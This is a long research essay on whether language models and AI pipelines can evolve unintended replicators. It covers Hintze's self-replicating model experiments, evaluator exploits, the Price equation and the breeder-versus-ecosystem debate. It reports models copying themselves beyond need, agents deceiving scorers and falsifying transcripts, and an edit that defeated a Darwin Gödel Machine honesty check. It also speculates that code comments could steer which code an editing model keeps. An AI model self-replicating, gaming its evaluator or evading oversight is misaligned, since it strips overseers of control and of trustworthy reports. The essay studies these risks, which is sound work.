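In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tried several ways for language models to reproduce, to find out whether they can evolve. Hintze worked mostly with tiny models, because observing selection takes many generations and large models cost too much to rebuild that often.

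A model with access to a computer could copy the file that holds its weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. But a lineage of exact copies can't evolve because the copies don't vary, so Hintze needed a form of reproduction that introduces errors.

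### A genome that trains the next model

Each organism in the main experiments consists of a text, which is its genome, and a small language model that learns the text. It reproduces in four steps:

1. The environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a Python program in an empty folder.
2. This program writes a second one, the trainer, which builds a new model and trains it on the phrase "Let there be life!" followed by the genome itself.
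3. The box gives the trained model the phrase and samples what comes next, one byte at a time, picking each byte at random according to the model's probabilities.
4. The resulting text is the genome of a child, and the cycle starts again.

The genome therefore does two jobs. It is the program that builds the model and also the text that the model learns to reproduce. Any byte that the model gets wrong in step 3 is a mutation. If each byte has the same chance $\epsilon$ of coming out wrong, the model copies a genome of $L$ bytes exactly with probability

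$$(1-\epsilon)^L.$$

The first ancestor has 1,791 bytes and a model with about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 43 of the 60 offspring were exact copies, which implies an error rate of about one byte in 5,400. All the other offspring were nonviable, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One saved its model under the name "ox.tering.model", so the box did not find it. To check that children inherit mutations, Hintze added comments, which Python ignores, to the genome. In one mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of its children carried the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

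The box runs everything in a sandbox. An organism has no network access, can't start other processes, can write only to its own folder and can't read other organisms' folders. These rules protect the computer and also limit what can evolve. A child can't get its parent's weights by copying the model file, and no organism can run another's trainer, so a parasite like those in Tierra would have no host.

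The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestors and the box and ran the experiments, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed its code and checked the results. Hintze also asked other models to write a genome. Five of nine flagship models wrote one whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. The provider's filter blocked the direct request to Opus 5.5, although the model had already written the ancestors as a coding agent. Every model was doing what its prompt asked, so these results show only whether models can write a self-reproducing genome.

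Hintze leaves open how such a replicator could arise without a designer. Soups of random programs do produce replicators, but those reported by Cicala and colleagues fit into 32 bytes, whereas Hintze's shortest working genome is 1,033 bytes long. A code-writing model could in principle produce such a replicator in one step, but Hintze did not test whether any model would do so unasked.

### Better copying in 16 generations

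For the first selection experiment, Hintze wanted a poor replicator that had room to improve. Its genome includes 48 comment lines, called genes, each holding a simple arithmetic operation such as "subtract 10 from r". The trainer adds these up to set the size of the model, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which is how far each step moves the weights. A mutated gene can't crash the program, so mutations can change the organism gradually. The ancestor's learning rate was far too low, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

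A population of 100 organisms then competed for computing. Each had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training its model used up $C$ trillion of them, and each child cost one trillion more, so an organism whose model trained successfully had

$$k = \lfloor 40 - C \rfloor$$

children. The box pooled all the children and drew 100 at random for the next generation. This is natural selection, not selection by score.

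The rate of exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. By the formula above, the error rate fell from about one wrong byte in 950 to one in 33,000. Two mutations account for the change. Each deleted a line break, which switched off two genes by joining them into one unreadable line.

| Organism | Cost of training (trillion operations) | Children | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
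| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the model slightly larger and increased the compute needed to train it, so its carrier had fewer children than the ancestor. It spread anyway because far more of those children worked. The second raised the learning rate. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation descended from the ancestor through both mutations.

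The experiment had a single population, which nearly failed, with only 7 to 12 viable organisms in each of generations 1 to 3. Chance matters a lot at that size, but an organism that leaves 12 exact copies where its ancestor left two has such a large advantage that drift is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that a language model can evolve by natural selection. The behaviour was intended, because Hintze built the experiment to reward good copying.

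### The sterile mutant

An earlier run started from the same ancestor, also with 100 organisms, but the box chose parents in proportion to their replication speed, $1/C$. This rule simplified the fixed budget, under which organisms with a low $C$ also had more children. In generation 17, the box picked a single mutant for 99 of the 100 parent places. Mutations had wrecked the mutant's genes, so its model had received almost no training and its $C$ was very low. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

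The code of the ancestor helps to explain how one organism could win so completely. A trainer that finds no readable genes falls back on its minimum settings, which are a model a quarter as wide as the ancestor's with no attention layers, and 100 training steps instead of up to 20,000. If a mutant costs $c$ and each of $m$ rivals costs $C$, the mutant's expected share of the draws is

$$\frac{1/c}{1/c + m/C} = \frac{1}{1 + mc/C}.$$

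For its expected share of the draws to reach 99% against 99 rivals, a model must train with about 1/10,000 of the compute that each rival uses. Nobody could train a working copier with so little compute in one step from this ancestor's settings, but a model that hardly trains at all can use that little.

The mutant was an evaluator exploit that happened to score well on speed. It was not a replicator, intended or otherwise, because it left no line of descent. In the formula $w = nvr$ from the first section, its $n$, the number of times the system picks a parent, was close to its maximum, but its $v$, the share of children that work, was zero. Measuring the parent's training more carefully would not have helped, because the speed was real. The fault showed only in the children, and by the time they failed, they had replaced everything else. An archive that kept earlier organisms as possible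 parents would have limited the loss to one generation's work instead of the whole population.

A population can survive selection for speed. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021), a program trains a neural network to write out the program's own code, and it can launch offspring only once the network has done so correctly. A program that skipped training to save time would therefore leave no offspring. Each program launched two mutated copies, and at most 16 programs could run at once. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time needed to replicate fell from 175 seconds to 41, and the population survived.

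The short RNA molecules that outcompete longer ones in a test tube are subject to the same condition. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA in Sol Spiegelman's experiments of the 1960s had lost all three of its genes after 74 transfers to a fresh mixture but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. Duim and Otto (2017), in *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, stress that the shortened molecules had to remain copyable. RNA without the recognition sequence might be shorter still, but the enzyme would not copy it. The sterile mutant, by contrast, could gain parent draws because the box awarded them for speed.

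Hintze also found a safe way to score speed. In a later experiment, an organism's fitness was

$$F = \frac{A^2}{C},$$

where $A$ is the share of its test offspring that are viable. A sterile organism scores zero, however cheap it is. Under this rule, one lineage cut its cost from 60 trillion operations per copy to 0.0026 trillion, more than 20,000-fold, and went on copying itself. (It had some extra protection, since the procedure replaced any child that had no viable offspring.) So the pressure for speed was not the problem in itself. The first rule had left out whether the offspring worked.

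### What happened to content that nobody selected

That lineage was one of three that Hintze followed one organism at a time. At each step, a few children competed and the best one replaced its parent, even if it was worse than the parent. The genomes carried different extra content: an abridged short story, a list of 100 facts, and a controller for a simple game.

In the game, blocks fall towards an agent that must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent has a blind spot between its sensors, so it has to remember what it has seen. Its controller is a row of 64 letters in the genome that determines what it does in each situation, and selection here depended only on the game score. The ancestor's controller handled about 47% of the trials correctly. After eight steps the lineage had beaten the best possible controller without memory, which scores 77.5%, and at step 107 the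 controller handled every trial correctly. The whole process took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

The lineage adapted quickly because its trainer varied the right part of the genome, the controller. It trained the model on eight versions of the text, each with about four of the controller's 64 letters changed at random, so the model learned to be uncertain only about the controller. An ordinary program that mutated only the controller did about as well. The box read the controller directly from the text, so the language model only had to copy the letters and never played the game. In *Neural Network Quine* (2018), by contrast, a single network had to reproduce its own weights and perform a second task, and the two tasks interfered with each other. The perfect controller is therefore stronger evidence that a replicating model can carry an evolving program than that the model itself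 could evolve a skill.

Content that was not under selection decayed in all three lineages. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly, down from 100. The story lost its title, and its wording drifted from the original. The story also shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, probably in part through selection, because a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy and that lineage's fitness depended on resource use.

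Even the copying code deteriorated in the lineage selected only for game performance. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed for each copy, and it persisted because resource use didn't affect selection. At step 97, the code that varied the controller damaged itself and could no longer write three of the 12 letters.

A larger population would not have prevented this kind of drift. If each copy has a chance $\mu$ of acquiring a mutation with no effect on fitness, a population of $N$ produces $N\mu$ of them per generation, and each has a $1/N$ chance of eventually taking over. The expected rate of change is

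$$N\mu \times \frac{1}{N} = \mu,$$

whatever the size of the population. Drift of this kind isn't replication for its own sake, and none of these errors spread because of what they did. But it does bear on unintended behaviour. If a pipeline copies imperfectly and scores only coding ability, say, then honesty or caution can wear away without anything having selected against them.

### Twelve populations that switched mutation off

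Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome. The model still writes out a program, but the program loads the parent's weights, changes each one with a small probability $p$, and saves the result as the child. The child inherits the weights and writes its own version of the program. This requires no training, so making a new model takes little more than copying a file.

The program also contained a controller for the falling-block game, and each additional trial an organism handled correctly made it 1.2 times as likely to become a parent. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The models had 10,761 weights, so the highest rate, $p = 10^{-4}$, changed an average of about one weight per child.

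Selection improved average accuracy only slightly, from 50% to between 57% and 60%, and even the best population reached only 77%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, typically after about 1,300 generations. The copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so most mutations that changed the program damaged its ability to reproduce. These harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

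Twelve other populations at that rate stopped changing. In each, nearly every viable organism eventually wrote "#0" in the middle of the line that mutates the weights. Python treats everything after "#" as a comment, so the program ran normally but skipped the mutation, and from then on every child was an exact copy of its parent.

This two-character change is an unintended replicator, because nobody put it there or rewarded it. It doesn't improve play, but its carriers have no children broken by mutation, and those children inherit it. If mutation breaks one in ten of an ordinary organism's children, an organism that doesn't mutate leaves 11% more working children than an ordinary one with the same game score. Its descendants would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 44 generations. The change took over 12 separate populations. The cloners in Spector's autoconstructive systems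 had much the same advantage, which is why he banned them.

Earlier work in Avida gives a good reason to expect this outcome elsewhere. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured which mutation rate produced the fittest populations in the long run, then competed organisms with that rate against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutators drove their rivals extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations do immediate harm, while the rare useful ones take longer to appear. Populations did evolve mutation rates close to the best one in a simplified world where improvement never required passing through a worse version first, but programs rarely meet that condition.

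Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations run under this rule died out. But at the lowest of the four mutation rates, about 97% of children would have had no changed weights even with the mutation code intact, so the rule gave nearly all of them a fitness of zero. A ban on clones can work only if organisms can reliably produce children that differ from them and still function.

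Random changes to weights may be the wrong tool for that because they affect both the copying code and the controller, whereas the successful lineage with the perfect controller varied only the controller. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that improves itself by reasoning about which weights to edit. Hintze's results on blind mutation are weak evidence about lineages that could make such deliberate edits, although leaving a working model alone would still have a short-term advantage.

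### Teaching a real model's child

The models described so far learned their own genomes and almost nothing else. To see what a useful model would have to do, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its makers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which is more than any genome could contain, so the child had to learn from its parent.

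Hintze fine-tuned the parent to write out a genome of 14,258 bytes. When run, the genome samples a large body of text from the parent, builds a child network of the same design and trains it to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. At regular intervals, the child also trains on the genome. Unlike the students in most experiments on subliminal learning, the child starts from random weights.

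The largest child learned from about two billion tokens, and the copying was very uneven:

| Measure | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks that passed | 64% | 14% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 14.5 | 29 |

On seven standard benchmarks, the child recovered about 36% of its parent's margin over random guessing, but it copied the genome well. Of 16 test offspring, 13 were working genomes and 11 were exact copies. The difference is unsurprising, because the child trained on the genome directly and learned everything else from samples. A text that every generation trains on can therefore survive almost intact in a lineage that is losing most of its abilities.

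Making this child took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre processor, for $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. More training would help, but it isn't clear how much, because a curve that levels off at 41% of the parent's margin fits the benchmark results as well as a straight line does. A child trained on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

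The experiment also did not produce a lasting lineage. One of the children wrote a genome that trained a grandchild, but the genome specified only 100 million tokens of text, and the grandchild had no viable offspring. A child trained on that amount had none either. Hintze had set the larger amounts used in the main tests by hand. A lineage with a higher setting in its genome might well last longer, but each generation would learn from a parent that had already learned less than the grandparent.

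These results address whether a real model can reproduce by teaching and what resources that takes. They provide no evidence about unintended replication, since nothing evolved and the researcher supplied the genome. The models that can write a replicator are also much larger than those that are practical to copy this way. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

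Hintze did not test another method, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on text that it inherits and varies. Each child would keep its parent's abilities and need only one fine-tuning run. This method is also the closest to what developers already do when they fine-tune one model on text that another has written.

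## What the cases share, and whether present pipelines meet the conditions

Unintended replicators have appeared in hand-seeded populations, random soups, scored programs and small language models. Evaluator exploits have appeared almost everywhere that scores determine an outcome. The table compares what each design allowed a candidate to do. In it, "evaluator" includes any file or record that the scores depend on, and "retention" means staying in the population or archive.

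| Case | What is copied | What does the copying | What varies | What selects | Can a candidate affect the evaluator? | Can it affect copying or retention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs | Their own code or a neighbour's | Instructions | Competition for memory and processor time | No evaluator | Yes |
| Stringmol | Strings | Other strings | Symbols | Binding and decay | No evaluator | Yes |
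| BFF soup | Programs | Code in either program of a pair | Bytes | Overwriting | No evaluator | Yes |
| EURISKO | Heuristics | Other heuristics | Conditions and actions | Worth scores and Lenat | Yes, by altering credit records | Yes, by creating or deleting heuristics |
| GenProg | Repaired programs | The system | Edits to code | Tests | Yes, by deleting answer files | Slightly, by tolerating later edits |
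| Autoconstructive evolution | Programs | The parent's code | Whatever the parent changes | A score | No known route | Yes, by cloning |
| Avida with Ofria's filter | Programs | Their own code | Instructions | Competition and the filter | No, but it can behave differently in the test | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents' code | The parent agent | Prompts, tools and workflow | Benchmark scores and number of children | Yes, in the honesty experiment | Partly, through skill at editing |
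| *Hyperagents*, parent-choice experiment | Agents' code | The parent agent | The same, plus the rule for choosing parents | The newest agent's rule | No | Yes, directly |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The system | Edits by a language model | A verifier | No, but it can exploit loopholes | Slightly, by tolerating later edits |
| AI Scientist's script | Running processes | The script's relaunch command | Nothing that offspring inherit | Nothing | Not by relaunching | Yes, by launching more processes |
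| Message board of July 2026 | Techniques | Agents that read about them | Details of the method | Agents' choices | Yes, by falsifying transcripts | Unclear, because nobody traced which versions spread |
| Training on model output | Traits | The training process | Strength of the trait | A judge or filter | Only if carriers become judges | Yes, through the text that carriers write |
| Hintze's weight-copying models | Weights | The program each model writes | Weights | A game score | No | Yes, by switching off mutation |

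Wherever an unintended replicator spread, candidates could change how the system made or kept their copies, and offspring inherited the change. This is partly true by definition. The selection column is more informative because it shows that replicators spread both in Tierra, which had no score, and among Hintze's models, where a score chosen by the designer influenced which ones became parents. A score therefore doesn't prevent unintended replicators from spreading if something else also affects how many working copies a candidate leaves.

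Researchers reported most of the cases in the table because something odd happened, so the table can't show how often these conditions lead to a replicator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, candidates could affect their own copying, yet nobody has reported an unintended replicator in either.

### Selection and transmission

A trait can become more common because its carriers leave more offspring, or because offspring acquire it from somewhere other than their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects.

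Let $z$ be the value of a trait in a parent, for example 1 if it carries the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w$ be the number of offspring it leaves, and let $\Delta z$ be the average value among its offspring minus its own. If $E$ means the average over all parents, the offspring have an average trait value of $E[w(z+\Delta z)]/\bar w$. Subtracting the parents' average, $\bar z$, gives

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

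The covariance term measures selection and is positive when carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers. The other term measures transmission, or how offspring differ from their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Dividing by $\bar w$, the average number of offspring, removes the effect of the population growing or shrinking.

Suppose 10 of 100 variants carry a trait with no effect on their scores, and every variant leaves the same number of offspring. All the carriers' offspring keep the trait, and 20% of the other variants' offspring acquire it through training data. The covariance is zero and the transmission term is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so the trait's share rises from 10% to 28% in one generation without any selection. If the 20% rate continued, more than half the variants would have the trait by the third generation.

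Excluding carriers as parents would not be enough to stop this. If the pipeline excluded all ten but still trained on their text, and the rate stayed at 20%, a fifth of the next generation would have the trait, twice the original share.

The equation doesn't show where the trait in the training data came from. If the carriers wrote the relevant text, the trait helps cause its own copies and is a replicator. If the trait came from public text that every variant trains on, it would keep appearing even if no variant carried it. Retraining without the carriers' text would help distinguish the two cases.

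In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) uses a version of the equation based on $r$, the share of a parent's offspring that have the trait. In the example, $r$ is 1 for carriers and 0.2 for the others, for an average of 0.28. Cadotte notes that a trait can spread even if every variant's $r$ stays the same, because variants with a high $r$ may leave more offspring. If carriers left 50% more offspring than the others, the trait's share would reach about 31%.

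The selection term includes success that results from a high score as well as success that doesn't. A standard identity splits it, with $s$ as the score:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[w\mid s],\,E[z\mid s]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w,z\mid s)\big].$$

The part that compares different scores is positive when variants with the trait tend to score well and high scorers leave more offspring. Useful traits and evaluator exploits both contribute to it. The part that compares variants with the same score would detect a trait such as switching off mutation. Either part can be positive by chance in a small population, so the pattern would have to recur over several generations or runs.

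### A market that made agents worse at arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on populations of 20 language-model agents that differed only in their system prompts. The agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and earned 100 currency units per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model wrote a replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

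In one market, agents paid one unit for each token they wrote, and wrong answers cost nothing. Agents that worked through the problem got more answers right but used more tokens. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%. In a second market, which fined agents for mistakes and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

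In a neutral version, the researchers removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs, this could be chance. If the rise was real, rewriting prompts tended to make agents more accurate, and selection for cheapness in the token market more than cancelled that effect.

Inaccuracy spread here as a by-product of the low cost that the market rewarded, so it wasn't an unintended replicator. But it shows that a payment rule can produce a result nobody wanted, even when no agent knows the rule or receives any feedback.

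### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection. According to *The Selfish Machine?* by Boudry and Friederich, he reasons that there will be many AI systems, that they will differ in fitness, and that some of their features will persist and spread more than others. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves under special conditions, such as kinship or the return of favours, which are unlikely to protect humans from far more capable machines. Hendrycks therefore expects AI systems to become selfish and dominant.

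The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios in an April 2026 PNAS paper, which The Living Library summarises. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The three warn that self-improving and self-deploying agents are pushing AI towards the ecosystem scenario.

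The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that AI is domesticated. In an article at Human Progress, Boudry defines domestication as human control over reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he applied this idea to the PNAS paper point by point. PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary in July 2026, alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026).

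Both sides think natural selection among AI systems in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably escape eventually. The two sides mainly disagree about how close that is.

They also disagree about how much follows from meeting the minimal conditions for evolution. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets them but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, variation is mostly small and undirected, and individuals inherit from few parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from one another. As a result, lines of descent become tangled and, in the philosophers' view, natural selection "loses traction".

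This is a fair point about lineages, but it is less reassuring about traits. In the Price example, the trait nearly tripled its share because it crossed between lineages. Deliberate changes can also have unwanted results. A language model deliberately wrote the edit that defeated the Darwin Gödel Machine's honesty check.

Müller and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from designed changes. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and design its own improvements, which would make it evolve faster than living things do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls such inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian. Both sides could be right, because designed changes can speed up evolution while keeping it closer to the designers' aims.

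### Who controls reproduction?

The PNAS paper describes techniques such as the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because humans chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the system, supports Boudry's view by describing it as a search for changes that measurably improve performance.

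Boudry has the better argument about the original system. The parent-choice experiment in *Hyperagents* is a harder case because the agents' own code chose the parents. Humans still set the tasks and could stop the run, but they had given up control over breeding, which is part of Boudry's definition of domestication. Boudry allows for degrees of domestication and counts house cats as only partly domesticated.

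The distinction between breeders and ecosystems also doesn't reliably predict where unintended replicators appear. Hintze's models and Spector's autoconstructive programs were both in breeder settings, with scores that humans had chosen, and both were vulnerable to variants that stopped changing. People can therefore control the score without controlling reproduction. This doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, who argue that domestication won't produce selfish, dominance-seeking AI, because none of the cases in the table involved a general drive for dominance.

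Müller and colleagues also object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public, and users, platforms and criminals may all favour different traits. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and dogs, often without intending to. When breeders have different preferences, it is less likely that everything evolves towards one selfish type.

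That reply justifies the word "domesticated" but makes it less reassuring. If breeding includes selection that nobody notices, domesticated AI may still have unwanted traits. People set the payment rule in the token market, but the market still selected agents that got nine out of ten answers wrong. Customers who checked the answers would presumably have stopped paying, so the danger is greatest where nobody checks the output.

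According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal and plant breeders chose traits that didn't affect the breeders' ability to control reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for intelligence, which may make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry counters that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to be programmed or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

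Chess programs are a weak test because getting better at chess doesn't let a program tamper with the rules, its rating or how it is copied. A coding agent's skill is more relevant because its evaluator is also software. The agents that looked for ways to deceive OpenAI's scorer in July 2026 had not evolved by competing to reproduce. Their behavior supports Müller and colleagues' worry about losing control, but not the claim that evolution is the likely cause.

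### Deception and what testing can miss

The two sides also dispute whether current AI systems deceive. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text mostly because they continue stories in which deception fits. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whatever its source, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation.

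Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that biological deception serves survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but its genes leave more copies if the markings work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model is different because fooling somebody doesn't affect its future propagation.

This may be true of an ordinary chatbot, but not of a candidate in a pipeline that breeds from high scorers, where fooling the evaluator can directly increase the candidate's number of offspring. Ofria's organisms even meet Boudry's stricter standard for Darwinian deception, which requires deceptive variants to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Boudry also argues that deception lowers a model's fitness because developers train it away, but they can only train away deception they detect.

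Müller and colleagues argue that human-controlled breeding can go wrong because testers will judge complex AI by its behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation), which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders judged dogs this way for millennia without understanding genetics.

Behavioural testing can't rule out rare failures. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and a system that handled a million similar requests a day would then fail about 1,000 times daily. Dog breeders couldn't rule out rare failures either, but a dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas a model's fault is present in every copy.

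Some of the exchange is about policy rather than evidence. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that delaying a technology can also cause harm, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. Whether today's pipelines meet the conditions for unintended replication doesn't depend on who is right about policy.

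### Copying ability is not evidence of selection

Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves by exploiting vulnerabilities in other computers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that more than half of 21 models tended to make too many copies of themselves under operational pressure. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in every trial, but Qwen always made more copies than needed and Claude never did.

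These tests show what models can do when researchers instruct them to replicate or put them in situations that encourage it, but not that any pipeline selects for replication. The reply to Boudry concedes that the copying observed so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though its three authors think such copying could lead to an ecosystem scenario. To supply the missing evidence, Cadotte says, researchers would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

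A successful copy also doesn't mean that a population will grow. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that additions must outpace losses. If 100 agents make 20 new ones in the time it takes defenders to shut down 30, the population shrinks.

A pipeline can also produce an unintended replicator without selecting for any ability to spread between computers. For example, the two-character change that switched off mutation in Hintze's models affected only how a program made its next copy. Tests of whether a model can copy itself to another server would not detect a change like this.

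### Which conditions pipelines meet now

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeders and ecosystems needs measurable tests. They propose checking a system for five properties:

- it can replicate or create new instances by itself
- prompts, memories, code or other features persist and pass to later versions
- something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
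- rewards, benchmarks, markets or survival create selection
- the system can act on its environment, for example through a browser or a command line

This is a useful way to find evolutionary loops, but many pipelines have inheritance, variation and selection by design. The last two columns of the table would help distinguish these pipelines, because they show whether a candidate can influence its own score or copying.

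Evaluator exploits need only a score with a loophole and a search that finds it, and current pipelines clearly meet both conditions. It is less certain that they meet the conditions for unintended replicators, and the routes open to replicators depend on the type of pipeline.

Among present pipelines, archives of self-modifying agents come closest to meeting the conditions, because each agent writes its own successor. They come closer still if the agents are also allowed to choose which agents become parents.

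In program evolution, the system does the copying, so a candidate program has fewer ways to influence its own copying. But a language model reads the parent program before editing it, so text in the program could affect what the model keeps. Comments in ACES puzzles changed the labels that a language model gave the puzzles. A comment such as "essential, do not remove" might similarly protect useless code, though nobody appears to have tested for this.

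Merging gives models even less influence, but if two models have the same score, the one whose weights still work after averaging would leave more viable children.

Training on model output lets models inherit traits from other models without any model copying itself. Researchers have not yet shown that any trait spreads this way because it gives the models that carry it an advantage over equally capable models without it.

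How long a pipeline runs also matters. Suppose that a variant leaves $1+a$ times as many working offspring as others with the same score. Starting from one copy in a population of $N$, it needs about

$$t = \frac{\ln(N-1)}{\ln(1+a)}$$

generations to reach half the population. With $N=1{,}000$ and an 11% advantage, that is about 66 generations. Chance would also eliminate roughly four in five such variants early on, if their numbers of offspring vary at random around the average. The main Darwin Gödel Machine run had only about 41 working agents in total, so no lineage in it could have lasted 66 generations.

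Short runs therefore give weak replicators little time to spread, and a pipeline that starts over for each project loses whatever has accumulated. This protection disappears if one project's outputs become training data for the next. A trait that enters 20% of new models through shared data, as in the Price example, can reach most of the population within three generations.

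## Experimental controls from digital evolution and their use in model pipelines

An engineer might find the same useless block of code in most of an archive. It could have spread by luck, by sitting next to something useful, or by helping its carriers reproduce. Researchers who evolve programs have long had to distinguish between these causes, and they usually do it by rerunning the population with one thing changed. Most of their methods would also work on a model-generation pipeline, though hardly anyone has tried them there.

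### Adaptation or chance?

In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) controlled for chance in Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. They used a "neutral shadow", a parallel run in which selection is random. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the shadow reproduced, and whenever one died, a random member of the shadow died. The shadow had the same births, deaths and mutation rate as Echo, but how long a genotype (exact genetic make-up) lasted there did not depend on how well adapted it was.

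They then compared how long genotypes lasted. If $a_i$ is the number of time steps for which genotype $i$ has existed, and $D$ is the number of genotypes alive, the average is

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i a_i.$$

Only the excess over the shadow's average counts as evidence of adaptation. There was almost no excess when Echo's agents rarely interacted and the tax on their resources was low, but genotypes lasted much longer in Echo than in its shadow when agents interacted often and the tax was higher. Echo's settings therefore determined whether its results showed adaptation or were indistinguishable from chance.

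Without a shadow run, researchers have to guess how large a population chance alone can produce. Earlier studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, counted a species as successful once it passed an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that a shadow run gave nearly the same results as the real run between 10 and 50 individuals, so only species above 50 were likely to owe their numbers to adaptation.

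A trait can also spread through an archive by chance. Suppose an archive starts with two agents, one of which carries a harmless comment. The pipeline never deletes agents and picks each parent at random, and a carrier's children always inherit the comment. Once the archive holds 41 agents, every number of carriers from 1 to 40 is equally likely, so the comment will be in at least 90% of the archive in one run out of ten, even without selection.

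A pipeline's shadow should not make everything random, because developers already know that high scorers have more children. They want to know whether anything else matters. A suitable shadow would contain only labels and scores:

1. Record every successful birth in the real archive, with the scores of the parent and the child.
2. For each birth, pick a shadow parent at random from the entries whose score is close to the real parent's. The shadow child gets the real child's score but its shadow parent's label, such as "has the comment".
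3. Repeat the whole process 10,000 times, and count how often the label becomes as common as it did in the real archive.

If that almost never happens, carriers left more working children than their scores explain. This would take minutes on a laptop because no agent has to run. Nobody appears to have tried it on a pipeline, and it can't account for a trait that the language model keeps adding by itself.

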